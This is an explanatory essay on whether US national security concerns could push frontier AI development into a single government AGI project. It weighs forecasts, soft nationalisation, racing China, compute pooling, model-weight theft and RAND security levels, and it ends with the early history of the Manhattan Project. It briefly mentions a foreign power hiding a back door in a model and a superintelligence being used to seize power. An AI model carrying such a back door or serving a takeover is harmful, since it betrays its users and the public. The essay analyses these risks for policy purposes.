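# National security and the prospect of a single government AGI project

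## What would a single government AGI project be?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that would match people across the full range of cognitive work. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines it loosely as human-level performance on "a wide variety of tasks". Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) defines it more strictly as AI that equals or beats people in every cognitive area. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people. In the United States, a few private companies are competing to build these systems. People in Washington and in the AI field have argued for several years over whether the government will end up pulling that work into one programme of its own.

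A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. During training, a company runs huge amounts of data through specialised chips, and the process adjusts the numbers until the model performs well. The finished numbers, called the model weights, fit in a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Compute, which means the chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them, is much harder to steal.

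A frontier lab is a company able to train the most capable models of its time. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, counts "three or four" and compares them to heavy industry, since they now control land, buildings, grid capacity and gas turbines as well as computers. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI lab is Google DeepMind. Elon Musk's xAI is usually listed as an American frontier lab too. The best Chinese models that anyone can download are some months behind. So a US government that wanted to take charge would have to deal with only a handful of firms.

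A government-led effort to build AGI is often called a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, after the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended starting one. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) supported a mega-project but preferred the Apollo moon programme as its model, because Apollo drew on the whole of society. An executive order later set up the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for speeding up science with AI, and called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". That comparison is easy to misread because, as an article in the Hamiltonian Journal points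 out, Genesis is a scientific platform based in government laboratories, with no mechanism for bringing in the private companies that know how to build AI at the largest scale.

### How many projects, and who controls them

A single government AGI project, in the full sense, is one programme that does all of a country's frontier AGI development and that the government owns or directs. It is an extreme case in both how few organisations in the country are developing AGI and how much control the government has over them. These can vary independently, but talk of a Manhattan Project for AI tends to conflate them.

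| | Little government control | Tight government control |
|---|---|---|
| **Several projects** | Competing private labs | Separate labs under state direction |
| **One project** | A private monopoly | A single government project |

The United States started in the top left, with separate labs and little government involvement. The government could become much more involved without any lab closing or merging. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, which covers events up to June 2026, expects roughly this. It predicts that the labs will stay in private hands but come to resemble defence contractors, with security clearances, classified work, mandatory reporting and priority access for the government in a crisis. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that is sceptical of merging the labs, also treats heavy government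 involvement as very likely and centralisation as a separate matter. The government can be heavily involved through defence contracts and public-private partnerships.

A government could even use its control to keep more than one project going. Forethought suggests, among other measures, forcing the leading lab to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell rival projects the weights of models that took a tenth as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) to train as its best one. These measures would be drastic intrusions into a private business.

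The number of AGI projects can also fall without government action, because training runs keep getting more expensive. Some people expect cost alone to leave only one project, but economies of scale may still leave two or three. Forethought points out that a second project has a reason to enter as long as revenue is more than double the cost. For example, if training an AGI cost $100 billion and the finished system earned $250 billion, two companies could split that revenue and both cover their costs, but three could not. Antitrust law also discourages monopoly.

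A private monopoly could also arise through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. A lab with a small lead might then pull away from everyone else. In the extreme case, it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower every rival, including governments. Forethought takes this danger seriously but thinks that outside oversight and forced sharing could reduce it to very low levels. Labs might instead consolidate voluntarily. OpenAI has long had a "merge and assist" clause, a promise to stop competing and help if another suitable project gets close to AGI first.

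Control needs a definition too, since nearly every government has some say over nearly every industry. The most exact one comes from Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025), in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, a forecasting study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They call a project government-led only if the government decides when to start and stop developing the model and also acquires the finished model, so that it can deploy its copy as it sees fit. Two of their examples don't meet this definition. In the first, the White House gets a daily report on a company's training run and can halt it on safety grounds, but never does, and the company releases the model as it pleases. This project isn't government-led because the government never acquires the model. In the second, a law requires companies to hand over a copy of any model with certain military uses,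 but the government doesn't lead the development because officials have no part in the training.

This test measures control but not the number of projects, so a government-led project could pass it even if three private rivals were still training models.

### The forms it could take

Anderson-Samways and Delaney surveyed six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. Because the term AGI is hard to use in forecasts, they asked instead about an AI system that makes the algorithmic research of leading AI teams ten times faster. If such a system first appears in the United States by the end of 2035, participants put the probability that a government-led project will have built and acquired it at 34% on average, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. They then divided that probability among five forms such a project could take. They disagreed considerably about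 the total but much less about how the forms ranked, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

A consortium, in which the government coordinates two or more labs in a centralised project or merges them outright, ranked first at 14%. Four participants thought that the government would rather draw on expertise from all the companies than pick a winner. One added that a consortium might need coordination more than new money from Congress. However, the companies are rivals and might work together badly. The 14% is also partly due to the definition, which counts any arrangement with two or more labs.

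A single private contractor got 9%. In this scenario, one lab signs willingly because it is trying to build AGI anyway, the contract brings money and perhaps legal protection, and refusing might lead the government to use more coercion later.

The remaining forms are less consensual or start further behind. A state laboratory, where the government hires the researchers and runs the project, got 4%. Government labs trail industry badly in compute and even more in talent, and the study found no effort under way to catch up. One participant imagined a shortcut in which the government bans AGI research at private companies and then hires the people who lost their jobs.

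Nationalisation, the transfer of a private company or its assets to state ownership, also got 4%. The state might take a whole lab, the team and equipment behind one model, or only the half-trained weights. The study's category covers only takeovers during the project. Two participants thought it more likely that the government would wait until training had finished and it had seen impressive results. Employees can also resign in protest, so the government might own a lab without the people who made it work.

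Legal compulsion came last, at 3%. In this scenario, the company stays private but the government orders it to build the system, perhaps under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Five participants thought this more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI. Two thought it would be pointless because the companies are already racing towards the same goal.

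The government could own an AGI project without employing its staff, a possibility this list partly hides. The United States already has a standard arrangement of this kind, the government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*, the model began at the nuclear weapons laboratory that is now Los Alamos, where the government owned the site, buildings and equipment while the University of California supplied the employees and managers. Sixteen of the Energy Department's seventeen laboratories work this way today, including Sandia, which a Honeywell subsidiary runs. In an AGI project with this structure, the government would own the data centres and probably the weights, and a company such as OpenAI or Google would supply the staff. The government would then not have to recruit AI researchers on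 civil-service terms.

None of these forms yields a *single* project on its own. A government can set up a laboratory, hire a contractor or seize a company while the other labs carry on. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue for public ownership on public-good grounds, but taking over those two companies would leave Google's lab in private hands. To end up with one project, the government would also have to absorb the remaining projects or stop them. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say that a successful US national project would probably have to do both, though they think attempting one would be far too dangerous.

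Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the second step might work without changing who owns the AI companies. The Defense Production Act gives the president authority over the distribution of materials and services essential to national defence. If the government used that authority to claim the compute that frontier training requires, nobody outside its project could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this, particularly if Congress or the courts object.

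Barnett and Scher leave open whether a national AGI project would be a single mega-project or an umbrella over several distinct ones, and two teams under one budget can still race each other. The project also need not be purely national, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours an American-led partnership with allied governments. It is also unclear which part of the US government would be in charge. Anderson-Samways and Delaney's participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a successful government-led project, and the rest to civilian agencies such as the Energy Department.

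### Soft nationalisation

Cheng and Katzke (2024) offer the best-known alternative in *Soft Nationalization*, written partly in answer to Aschenbrenner. They think the Manhattan Project picture covers a narrow and fairly unlikely set of possible outcomes. They use "total nationalisation" in the traditional sense, to mean that the government takes full ownership and control of a private industry. In soft nationalisation, the government uses many separate policy levers to gain control over an industry's direction and applications without taking full ownership. Cheng and Katzke expect the US government to pull more of these levers as its security worries grow, and to seize companies only as a last resort.

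Cheng and Katzke sort the levers into thirteen groups, each running from mild to severe. Oversight might begin with access to monitoring data and go as far as permanent government liaisons inside the labs, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors at power plants. Limits on development start with a duty to report large training runs and escalate to prior approval, licences, and finally a ban. Staff might need security clearances or permission to travel. The government could cap how much compute one company may use, or decide centrally who gets chips.

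Government shareholding could range from a minority stake to full ownership. The government might buy 10 to 25% of a company, or hold a "golden share" that carries a veto over major decisions. It might take a majority stake, as it did with General Motors in 2009, or buy a firm outright, as Cheng and Katzke say it did with the railway company Conrail in 1976. In June 2026, President Trump said that the government might take direct stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Minority stakes in all three would give the government more influence without reducing the number of labs.

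The essay also sketches how the government might combine these levers. In one scenario, set in 2029, US intelligence learns that China has made a breakthrough in autonomous drone swarms. Washington responds with security clearances for key researchers, government seats on the labs' boards, permits for advanced chips and a large military development partnership, but it doesn't merge any labs. In the most severe scenario, set in 2035, a biotech start-up's AI turns out to make extremely lethal viruses easy to design. The government buys the start-up, moves its staff into a national AI agency and bans similar research elsewhere, but the general-purpose labs stay private.

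Cheng and Katzke give several reasons for expecting this gradual path. American policymakers mostly credit private competition for the country's lead in AI and would fear losing that lead if they ended the competition. Taking over the companies would also be expensive. When the essay appeared, Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and Nvidia, the dominant chip designer, was worth about $3 trillion. Taking only the AI labs would be cheaper, but the labs are so entangled with the rest of their parent companies that the owners would fight it in court and in Congress. And the government probably doesn't need to own anything, because it can achieve its national security goals through some combination of policy levers at far less cost.

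The term "soft nationalisation" is too broad at its mild end, since many industries file reports and admit inspectors without anyone calling them softly nationalised. The authors conceded this in discussion under the essay, at least for the monitoring and oversight levers. The idea has still held up well. By mid-2026, The Cairo Review described soft nationalisation as "already underway" in the United States.

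The essay's case against a single project is uneven, though. Its points about market value and shareholder resistance count heavily against buying the companies. They count for less against a consortium, or against a government that rations chips until only one project can train, because neither requires a purchase. Cheng and Katzke themselves concluded that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it. The essay's remaining objections to these other routes are the worry about killing competition and the claim that less drastic measures will satisfy the government. That claim depends on what threat the government fears and whether it trusts several separate companies to deal with that threat.

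## Why might national security lead a government to want one project?

The best-known argument that milder controls won't be enough comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner. His forecast of a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 is the subject of *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He presents it as a prediction of what officials will do, although he spends much of the chapter explaining why they would be right. His argument runs roughly like this:

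1. AI companies are a few years away from AGI, and superintelligence will follow soon after.
2. Superintelligence will be a decisive military technology, and even a lead of months could matter.
3. Officials will come to believe this and will act on it.
4. Private companies can't protect such a system from foreign spies, and nobody should want them to command it.
5. So the leading labs will merge into one project under the government.

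Someone could accept the first four premises and still reject the fifth.

Aschenbrenner wasn't alone in expecting AGI soon. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the company Gladstone AI, drew on interviews with more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and special forces operators. Lab insiders said that by February 2025 AI had written as much as half of their lab's code. This is evidence of what people inside the labs believed, and officials would ask those people for their views.

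The military premise is mostly inference. Aschenbrenner thinks the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s, and he worries about superhuman hacking, new biological weapons and stealthy drone swarms that could attack the American nuclear deterrent. A lead of months could matter quickly in hacking, which needs only computers, but would probably matter less for drones, which have to be built. Still, a government might act on a modest chance that he is right.

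Aschenbrenner cites Covid to argue that officials will act. In late February 2020 hardly anyone in power took the disease seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expects the same pattern with AI once officials see a frightening demonstration or discover that Chinese spies are inside the labs. Covid does show how fast the government can move when officials are scared, but it is weaker evidence that they would centralise AI development, since the government paid several competing companies to develop vaccines and didn't merge them.

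Aschenbrenner imagines defence contracts or a joint venture between the government, the labs and the big cloud companies. He doesn't expect a literal takeover, though he doesn't rule one out. The labs would agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The comparison weakens his case, because those are separate companies that compete for the same contracts.

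### Reaching AGI before a rival

Beating China is the motive with the most official backing. In its *2024 Report to Congress*, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report, which made 32 recommendations. The AGI programme came first among the ten they considered most important.

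The commissioners wanted Congress to give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the top priority in a system that puts defence orders ahead of commercial ones. Neither step would merge any labs. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, told Axios in *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that it would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He described the Manhattan Project and Apollo as contracts with industry too. So the most prominent official call for a "Manhattan Project" was for the government to fund a race, probably among several companies.

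The commission gave general reasons. Its supporting chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), rests on the idea that the country ahead in key technologies will become more powerful than its rivals and benefit economically for decades, especially where it pays to be first. But the commission also found in that chapter that the United States led China in AI models and total compute, and that the United States and its allies led in advanced chips.

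The journalist Garrison Lovely made the sharpest criticism in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the same day as the report. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but Lovely found no evidence of this in the 793-page report, which mentioned AGI only where the commission recommended building it. China's 2017 national AI plan does aim for world leadership by 2030, but Lovely thought its target for the size of the industry looked like ordinary industrial ambition. He didn't claim to know that China *wasn't* racing. He compared the warning to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American hawks said the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States, though it actually had four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens.

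Lovely also noticed that the commission had defined its goal inconsistently. It described AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A programme might build systems that match people years before it builds any that surpass the best of them.

Kuiken responded to the lack of evidence by arguing that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, and shouldn't wait for intelligence agencies to report that the United States had fallen behind. That's a reasonable attitude to a secretive rival, but it would justify a race no matter what China was doing.

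*Two Loops* (2026), a later paper by the USCC's researchers, makes the case for a race to AGI look even weaker. It describes a Chinese strategy based on open models and on putting AI to work in factories, which then produce data for better AI. It warns that China might gain an advantage this way even if American controls on training compute succeed. If so, an American project could reach AGI first without removing that advantage.

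Wanting to be first is therefore a reason for a government to fund AGI development and give it priority access to supplies, but it is a reason to want a single project only if a single project would be faster.

### Pooling compute

The main reason to think a single project would be faster is that the labs could combine their chips. Aschenbrenner wants the West to "use every GPU we can find" (the chips used to train most AI models) and to build a trillion-dollar cluster of them in the United States.

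Merging labs would make larger training runs possible sooner. If three labs with equal amounts of compute put all of it into one training run, that run could be three times as large as any of them could do alone. If each lab's compute was going to quadruple every year anyway, the merger would bring the larger run forward by about nine and a half months. If compute was only going to double every year, the gain would be about 19 months. The merger wouldn't make compute grow any faster after that, but on Aschenbrenner's view a head start of several months might be decisive.

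This is an upper limit, because labs also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, whose payments help fund the next run. In their Forethought research note on whether there should be one Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson list other drawbacks. A central project would probably be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas, and China might respond by centralising too or by trying to slow the Americans down. They couldn't tell whether the United States would come out ahead.

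Still, this motive is a more direct reason for a single project than the other motives are, because chips training one model can't train another at the same time. But the labs wouldn't all have to merge. A government could send most of the chips to one favoured lab and leave the other labs to do smaller work, as with the rationing idea Hastings-Woodhouse describes.

### Preventing theft

Aschenbrenner thinks security "alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project". A training run may cost billions of dollars, but if China copied the resulting weights, the United States would lose its lead.

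*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, published in The Cipher Brief, argues that China could immediately use a stolen model to find unknown software flaws and attack American infrastructure. If China stole an internal model built to automate AI research, it could also gain a lasting benefit by using that model to develop its own next generation of models.

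#### How exposed are the labs?

Harris and Harris made the boldest claim about the current state of lab security: "All of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). Insiders told them that state hackers were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher said there was a running joke that their lab was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything in it.

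Harris and Harris also point out that US intelligence agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, while Chinese agencies do so freely, so the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's progress than the US government does. They conclude that the United States has no lead until its labs are secure. In the scenario that worries them most, China waits until an American lab is close to superintelligence, copies what it needs, quietly sabotages the lab and finishes the work at home.

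It is hard to judge from outside how much weight this deserves, because the sources are anonymous and parts of the report are blacked out. The public cases that Harris and Harris cite include a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, phishing emails to OpenAI staff and the theft of a Microsoft cryptographic key, but no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. It would be surprising if Chinese intelligence weren't trying to get into the labs, but the claim that it is "almost certainly" inside every one is stronger than the public record supports.

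#### RAND's security levels

A computer system may be secure against some attackers but not others. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the think tank RAND by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), sets out five security levels according to which attackers a system could stop.

| Level | Attackers that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
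| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

The top two security levels, SL4 and SL5, differ in how much a state wants the model weights. SL4 should stop most of the operations a capable intelligence agency runs, and SL5 is meant to stop the few that matter most to it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn SL5 into detailed requirements, assumes attackers with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. If AGI is as important as Aschenbrenner believes, stealing its weights would be one of an intelligence agency's top priorities.

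An older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most AI labs at SL2 or SL3 and estimated that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development.

Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, explained in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) why he doesn't expect companies to reach Security Level 5 (SL5) alone. A company suffers only part of the harm when somebody compromises its AI. If a foreign power hides a back door in a model for use in wartime, for example, the company's peacetime profits don't change. A lab that spends heavily on security also falls behind rivals that don't. Nevo saw the effects of these incentives in the companies' published plans. Google DeepMind intended to use only SL2 for models that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no concrete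 security standard for comparably dangerous models.

Even a willing company would lack some of what SL5 requires. The government has been reluctant to share its technology for making hardware tamper-resistant. It can also clear staff to see classified warnings about spies. Agencies such as the NSA can test a lab's defences with the methods a hostile state would use, which commercial testers can't reproduce. Nevo also writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a determined, highly capable state. Building such data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars and involve several government departments.

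Nevo wants the government to own the secure sites and run them through partnerships with industry, much as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. He also wants to develop the security tools in advance, so that companies or the government can put them in place quickly if a model turns out to need them. He doesn't propose a merger, and the government could secure several labs this way without combining their research.

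#### Is one project easier to protect?

Hadshar and Davidson give the most careful comparison but don't reach a firm answer. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more to spend on security than any one lab, and better access to the government's own protection.

However, a single project would be a more valuable target, so foreign agencies might attack it harder and sooner, before its defences were ready. It might not be easier to protect, either. Merging projects would reduce the number of security systems, but the number of people and buildings depends on the total size of the effort. If three labs with 1,000 trusted employees each became one crash programme with 5,000, spies would have 2,000 more people to try to recruit.

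Suppose three labs have equally good models, and each has a 20% chance of losing its weights to China in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A merged project with a 40% chance of losing its weights, twice that of any one lab, would still leave the country slightly safer. But if the government helped each separate lab cut its risk to 5%, the combined risk would fall to about 14%, which is lower than the risk from one project at 20%. These numbers are invented and aren't evidence about the real risks, but they show why the security case for one project depends so much on whether the government can protect several labs as well as it could protect one.

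Besides model weights, a rival could steal a lab's training methods and use them with its own chips. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to attack such secrets and makes compartmentalisation the central principle of defence, so that each person knows only what their work requires. Separate labs already provide some of this protection unintentionally, because a spy at Anthropic doesn't learn OpenAI's methods. Much of the appeal of a merger is that it would bring everyone's best ideas together, but the new project would then have to compartmentalise them again internally.

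A merger would also leave some weaknesses in place. Harris and Harris found that data centres depend on Chinese-made components, which China could use for surveillance or sabotage. They warned that a national project using the existing supply chain would risk building those components into its most sensitive sites.

An intrusion at OpenAI in July 2026, made public that September, shows how ordinary some of the weaknesses are. *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), by Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of the security start-up Hacktron, describes how the three started from OpenAI's public community forum, took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts, and used one of them to reach the company's internal code repository. This took them less than 72 hours, according to Plumb's *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (2026). They proposed one harmless code change to prove that they had access,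 and then stopped.

Their test was authorised under OpenAI's reward programme for people who find security flaws. According to Lü Qian's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), the repository contains code related to OpenAI's algorithms but no model weights. OpenAI described the access as limited, paid the team $6,500 and fixed the problem on its side. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had at one point moved about a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work, where they found and fixed some serious problems.

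The test shows that three people could get close to a leading lab's research secrets, though not that anyone could have taken a model. A state agency would have had far more people. The attackers also had help from AI. They failed with a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and succeeded the day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. As models improve, small groups will be able to attempt attacks that used to require many people, so a lab that doesn't improve its security will drop down RAND's scale.

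None of this is evidence that a merged project would have done better. A government project that used the same forum software and login system would have had the same vulnerability. The remedy is to isolate sensitive work from everyday company systems, which the government could require of three labs or one. The theft argument justifies deep government involvement in the labs' security, but it justifies a single project only if the government lacks the people, money or time to protect more than one. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that the government is so limited, but they say they aren't security experts and list this among the ways they could be wrong.

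### Preventing proliferation

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, groups or people. The risk overlaps with that of theft, but involves weaker thieves. Aschenbrenner fears that if private start-ups develop superintelligence, it will reach dozens of rogue states, and he doubts that the labs are on course to keep out even North Korea.

A single project might help more against terrorist groups and small states than against China. Hadshar and Davidson reason that merging the labs would make theft harder for everyone but would give China in particular a stronger motive to try. China has the resources to overcome better defences, but most terrorist groups and small states don't, so the extra security would probably keep more of them out.

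Weights can also spread without theft if a company publishes them for anyone to download. Aschenbrenner opposes this for the most advanced systems, though he expects models a couple of years behind the frontier to remain open. A single government project could refuse to publish its weights, but a law could also stop several private labs from publishing theirs. Merging American labs would not affect the Chinese models that people can already download.

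That is why Aschenbrenner also wants an international arrangement. Under his plan, the United States and its allies would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and other countries would agree not to build their own and to accept limits on dangerous uses. He takes the idea from Cold War nuclear agreements. The US government would need enough authority over American labs to keep its side of the bargain, but it wouldn't need to merge them. Proliferation is some reason to have fewer projects, but a much stronger reason to have strict rules on security and release.

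### Military power in private hands

Even if a lab solved its security problems completely, its chief executive would have sole control of a system that might be more powerful than the armed forces. Aschenbrenner finds this intolerable, and asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in command of the nuclear arsenal. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government without much help from employees, because AI would have replaced most of them.

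He has little faith in the labs' own safeguards, which he says collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He is presumably referring to OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within days. Public institutions have a longer record. The US military could seize power at home, but courts, elections and officers' respect for the law have helped prevent that for more than two centuries. Kuiken would simply rather the US government had AGI than the Chinese government.

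Aschenbrenner mentions a complication with the nuclear comparison in a footnote. Private companies make parts of American nuclear weapons but never possess a complete one. The same separation is hard to maintain in AI, because the company that trains the model has the finished system on its own computers. A government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory would come closer to the nuclear arrangement.

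Of the five motives, this one gives the strongest reason for government control but little reason to prefer any particular number of projects. Aschenbrenner worries about a private person having the final say over a weapon. The government could take that control away from three companies as well as from one. Merging them would create a new danger by removing the rival labs that might notice and expose an abuse of power. Harris and Harris want a national project but see this problem. They call for something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the system unchecked.

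### When is a technology strategic enough?

Governments call a great many things strategic, from steel to soybeans, and most of them stay in private hands. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, tried to work out when an asset really needs attention from the top of the state. They summarised their theory in a formula:

**Strategic level = Importance × Externality × Nationalization**

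*Importance* is the asset's economic or military usefulness. *Externality* is the gap between what firms or individual military services will do on their own and what would be best for the country. *Nationalization* is the extent to which the costs and benefits in that gap fall on one country and not its rivals. The term does not refer to state ownership here.

Because the factors multiply, a very low score on any one makes the product low. Machine guns matter in war, but a modern army can buy them easily, so they don't need a president's attention. Basic medical research has huge benefits that no company can capture, but those benefits spread to rival countries too.

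Frontier AI scores high on importance if even part of Aschenbrenner's military premise is right. It also scores high on externality, and the labs' underinvestment in security, which Nevo explains, is a clear example. The last factor, whether the benefits stay in the country, is less certain. If China can steal or quickly copy whatever American labs invent, then an American breakthrough helps both countries and gives the United States little advantage. Better security would make the labs more strategic in this sense by keeping the benefits at home.

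Ding and Dafoe also distinguish three reasons why the market may fall short, and each suggests a different policy for AI.

The *cumulative* logic applies where early leaders gain advantages that newcomers can't match. One example is aircraft engines, where Chinese firms still lagged despite government support, because research is expensive and experience matters so much. The cost of training frontier models fits this pattern, and so would recursive self-improvement. This logic gives a government some reason to concentrate resources.

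The *infrastructure* logic applies when a technology benefits the whole economy in ways its makers can't charge for, as American railways did in the nineteenth century. It probably applies to AI too. But these benefits come from wide use, and a secret government project that kept its best models to itself would delay them.

The *dependency* logic is about supplies that an enemy could cut off. In the First World War, the British blockade stopped Germany from importing Chilean nitrates, which it needed for explosives. The obvious equivalent is the advanced chips that American labs get from Taiwan. The remedy is to build factories elsewhere, and merging the labs wouldn't increase the supply of chips.

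So the theory gives Washington a good reason to intervene, but not much reason to want one project. It also suggests that the need for new intervention can shrink. Ding and Dafoe note that even nuclear weapons may score low on externality, because governments already take full responsibility for them. Similarly, each security gap the government closes at the existing labs would weaken the case for further control. Officials may not judge this well, though. Ding and Dafoe found that the United States made consistent mistakes in identifying strategic technologies during its rivalry with Japan in the 1980s and 1990s.

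### Is centralisation inevitable?

Some people who favour a single project think that it is inevitable, and that it is therefore sensible to start early and design it well. Hadshar and Davidson agree that this would follow if centralisation were inevitable, and they reply to three arguments that it is.

One argument is that AGI will become too expensive for more than one project. But as the earlier example of a $100 billion training run showed, high enough revenue could still support two. Hadshar and Davidson admit that paying for everything once might be more efficient, but markets don't always reach the most efficient result, and competition may produce enough new ideas to justify the duplication. Aschenbrenner's own forecast supports them, since he expected rising costs and secrecy to leave two or three leading players. On his account, the government would have to reduce that number to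 one.

Another argument is that recursive self-improvement will give the leading lab a decisive strategic advantage. Hadshar and Davidson reply that the outside oversight and forced sharing already described could prevent this. Requiring the lab to offer cheap access to its models, for example, would stop it from hoarding its capabilities or charging monopoly prices. This reply shows that a runaway lead can be prevented, but not that anyone will prevent it. The government would have to impose the rules before the lab became powerful enough to defy them, and a government frightened enough to do that might take over the lab instead.

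Aschenbrenner makes the remaining argument, that AGI matters so much to national security that the government will have to centralise it. Hadshar and Davidson reply that heavy government involvement doesn't require centralisation, and four of the five motives above support this, with pooled compute as the partial exception. Their reply is convincing about what a calm government would need to do, but Aschenbrenner expects one that is "incredibly late and hamfisted", and that perhaps acts only after it discovers a major theft. If officials had only months to secure three badly protected labs, they might well decide that they only had time to secure one.

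## How did atomic research become a single government programme?

The United States has turned an open scientific field into a government monopoly before. At the start of 1939, physicists in several countries were studying uranium and publishing their findings. By the end of 1942 the US Army ran most of the American work, and in 1946 Congress made the government's monopoly permanent. President Franklin Roosevelt heard a frightening warning about uranium in October 1939, but his government took more than two years to commit to building a bomb. By contrast, Aschenbrenner expects officials to move quickly on AI once something frightens them.

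### Two slow years

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium atoms split when neutrons (uncharged particles from the core of an atom) hit them. This splitting, which physicists named fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more atoms. Such a chain reaction might be controlled to run a power station or made fast enough to explode as a bomb.

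Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, three Hungarian physicists living in the United States, worried that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. According to the Library of Congress' *Einstein’s Fateful Letter* (2020), they originally approached Albert Einstein because he knew the Queen of Belgium and they wanted to keep Germany away from the uranium in the Belgian Congo. The letter Einstein signed that August went to Roosevelt instead. It warned that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and urged the US government to support research, as Einstein believed the German government was doing.

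Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of President Roosevelt, needed about two months to get a meeting with him about atomic research. Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about funding, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Energy Department's short official history, Roosevelt decided that he couldn't risk letting Hitler be the only one with an atomic weapon.

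Roosevelt started small, appointing a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards. In February 1940 the government made its first payment for uranium research, of $6,000. Universities were doing most of the work, and private foundations were still paying for it.

The scientists had good reasons to doubt that a bomb could be built. Only uranium-235, a rare form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, looked suitable. It is chemically identical to the rest, so scientists could separate it only by its slightly lower weight. A single instrument of the kind available in 1940 would have taken 27,000 years to collect one gram. Enrico Fermi, who was leading the chain-reaction experiments at Columbia University, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb".

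The fall of France changed how the research was organised more than it changed the science. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution in Washington, asked Roosevelt for a national committee on defence research, and Roosevelt approved it in less than ten minutes. Bush's committee absorbed Briggs's and funded it independently of the armed forces. Bush also stopped scientists from publishing on uranium and barred the foreign-born from membership, which excluded the refugees who had raised the alarm. The field therefore became secret while it was still small and nobody knew whether it would lead to a weapon.

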